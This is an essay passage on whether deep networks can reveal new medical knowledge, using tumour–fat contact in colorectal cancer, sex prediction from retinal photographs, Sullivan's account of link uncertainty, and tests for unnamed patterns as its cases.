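Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) presents this work as the first known demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The pathologists did learn the feature, but it is less clear that it was new. Pathologists in Germany, using only microscopes, had independently described places at the edge of a tumour where cancer cells touch fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. They called them SARIFA, for stroma areactive invasion front areas.

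Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two patterns in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. All 25 patches closest to the centre of the machine-derived cluster showed direct contact, as did 67% of the 175 patches they reviewed from the Graz study, but none of the 125 comparison patches did. In many of the other patches, a thin layer of tissue separated the tumour from the fat. Some showed only inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer, so the cluster doesn't fit its name perfectly.

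The difference between direct contact with fat and mere closeness to it may matter for prognosis. Among 138 cancers without direct contact in a public American collection, 45 had tumour cells close to fat, and these patients' survival was not significantly shorter than that of the rest. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the risk. If so, the tumour-adipose feature predicts survival mainly because it so often includes direct contact, and the experts' description, "adjacent to fat", was slightly too broad. But with only 45 patients in the group, closeness alone could still have a modest effect, and their overall survival did tend to be shorter.

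There is now much more evidence for direct contact than for the feature that came from the network. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined adjusted results from seven cohorts with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.53 (1.39–1.68) across five cohorts. All the studies were retrospective, and there were too few to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

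The evidence for stability is also mixed. The network in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* predicted whether the cancer had spread to lymph nodes, a different task, and led to a similar feature of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. But only 11 of the 35 example patches that Reitsam and Grosser's team reviewed showed direct contact, and some of the slides again came from Graz. The same team cites another network in which fibroblasts and the tissue around the tumour seemed more important than fat.

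No one yet knows why tumours beside fat are more dangerous. Reitsam and Grosser's team found that two genes involved in handling fatty acids, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in cancers with the tumour-adipose feature. The cancer may feed on fat, but a tissue sample with more fat cells would probably show more activity in these genes anyway. The feature's association with survival is still a finding about the disease, even without an explanation for it.

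### A patient's sex in a retinal photograph

Retinal photographs are a less complete case. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, although ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference. Sex isn't a disease, but it is a useful test because the labels are rarely wrong. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result.

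Other networks have since done the task with varying success. Korot, Pontikos, Liu and their co-authors tested a model that was 85.4% accurate in healthy eyes but only 69.4% in eyes with disease of the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) obtained an AUC of 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of eye patients.

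Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network detects. They trained one to recognise sex and studied visualisations of what influenced it. According to their conference abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023), this gave them 14 testable hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They then tested the hypotheses by measuring these properties directly in the photographs, rather than relying on the visualisations.

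The preprint *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* describes two rounds of tests. The team drew up a shortlist with 100 photographs not used in training, then tested it on another 400. The extra round guards against chance results. If 14 hypotheses were all false and the tests independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one passed at the usual 5% level. Requiring the same hypothesis to pass twice lowers that chance to about 3%.

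The hypotheses that held in the preprint include a darker area around the optic disc in men (d = 0.24), more vessel branches in men (d = 0.27) and more nodes in their vessel network (d = 0.30), where d is the difference between the men's and women's averages divided by the spread within each group. Their p-values, from 0.014 to 0.023, are modest for a test of several hypotheses at once. The brightness difference has some independent support from earlier work on young adults, described in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, in which women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities.

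These differences are far too small to explain the networks' performance. If the measurements follow bell curves, a d of 0.30 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. All three measurements together would give an AUC of only about 0.63 even if they were independent, and branches and nodes surely aren't. A single measurement would need a d of about 2.7 to give an AUC of 0.97. A larger set of known measures, including vessel angles and disc shape, reached 0.78 in the young adults. So the hypothesized differences between men's and women's eyes may be real but contribute little to a network's scores. Korot and colleagues' results suggest that the fovea matters too, though eyes with foveal disease may also differ in age or image quality.

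Delavari and colleagues also trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. The ophthalmologists performed no better than chance before the training and significantly better afterwards (d = 2.63), according to the published abstract, quoted in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023). That is a large and consistent improvement, but their accuracy may not have been high. If their scores had a spread of 4 percentage points, a rise from 50% to 60.5% would produce the same d.

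### Sullivan's missing link

The Monza and retina tests didn't require anyone to understand the network's weights. Sullivan argues that, in general, the main obstacle to using a model to understand the world is link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model with the thing it is meant to explain.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin lie on a board, and a coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although being in a minority isn't enough to make a coin move. The result is the same whether the model runs on a computer or a chessboard, so the details of the program don't matter. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers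 also need evidence that such preferences drive people's moves, and that evidence came only years later.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One is the melanoma network built by Esteva and colleagues. She thinks it can help doctors understand why some moles need a biopsy, because extensive evidence links the appearance of moles to melanoma.

Deep Patient used the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It improved accuracy by 15%, but it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the frequency of tests carried no information. This suggests that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions instead of disease. Sullivan thinks Deep Patient shows that prediction from records is possible and suggests correlations to investigate,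 but can't yet explain why people fall ill.

The last network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and Sullivan judges that other evidence counts against the theory or its account of faces. The network is so weakly linked to the origins of sexual orientation that it explains nothing about them.

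One objection to the melanoma case is that medicine's links between melanoma and certain appearances, such as irregular borders and a blue-whitish veil, don't show that a particular network uses them. The same dermatological literature applies to both imaginary networks with identical maps, even though one detects ragged borders and the other detects rulers. If that literature were enough to reduce link uncertainty, both networks would help doctors understand melanoma equally well, which is plainly wrong.

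DeGrave and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they tested a reproduction of Esteva and colleagues' network, which responded to how pink an image was.

Sullivan has a partial answer, because she doesn't claim that a complete black box can provide understanding. She wants some indication that a model uses "real difference makers" rather than proxies, and says that saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, go a long way towards showing this. That requirement makes her position more reasonable, but also makes it rely heavily on saliency maps, which Adebayo and colleagues found ineffective for detecting a false cue that the user didn't already suspect.

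A better defence would count experiments like the surgical ink one as evidence for the link, since they show what a network responds to without anyone inspecting a hidden layer. The link then has two parts, from the network to a visible property and from that property to the disease, and both need evidence. Sullivan's main claim that nobody has to follow every weight still holds with this change. But her ranking of the three networks does not follow from background science alone, since the melanoma network's place depends on facts about that network. Opacity and link uncertainty also become harder to separate, because learning which property a network uses reduces both.

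Sullivan also considers the worry that outside evidence, once available, makes the model unnecessary. She replies that a model can still explain after researchers have established the link, and that even if models are temporary tools, studying their inner workings is not what improves understanding of the world. The network behind the tumour-adipose feature fits the idea of a temporary tool quite well, since the pathologists in Monza did not need it to confirm the hypothesis about the feature. But they would not have had that hypothesis to test if Wulczyn and colleagues hadn't analysed what the network's scores depended on.

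### Patterns without a name

Requiring experts to agree on a name for a feature could exclude real discoveries. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that experts may miss a marker because current beliefs limit the hypotheses they consider, or because they can't grasp the full complexity of a disease. On this view, a network might track a real pattern that people have no concept for.

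In the retinal studies, ophthalmologists improved at a task on which they had previously done no better than chance, so doctors may be able to learn a concept they lack. Other patterns could be harder to learn, such as one that might consist of slight changes in 50 measurements, none of them noticeable alone.

Researchers can still test such a pattern if a program measures it the same way every time. A fixed measuring rule lets different researchers identify the same pattern, as a shared name does for pathologists. Researchers would set the rule before looking at new patients, check that retrained networks produce nearly the same values, and then test whether the values predict the disease at other hospitals after adjusting for known risk factors.

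*Uncovering Hidden Prognostic Patterns in Colorectal Cancer Histology Using Unsupervised Learning*, from 2026, applies part of this procedure. A network sorted 23,341 tissue patches from 493 patients into 30 clusters, three of which were consistently associated with survival. With 30 clusters, one or two would pass a single test at the 5% level by chance, so the check on 2,590 other patients is important. A risk score built from the three clusters and standard clinical factors separated high-risk from low-risk patients in that group, but much of the separation could come from the clinical factors, which include how far the cancer has spread. Adding the clusters to the clinical factors is a more informative test, and it improved predictions modestly but significantly.

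An unnamed pattern is harder to recognise as an artefact. Once pathologists had described one of the Graz clusters as out of focus, it was clear that the cluster might reflect the scanner. Without that description, it would have been only a number associated with the network's scores. An unnamed pattern therefore needs more varied tests than a named one. One such test is to compare its values in two scans of the same tissue, like the pairs that Witte and colleagues used.
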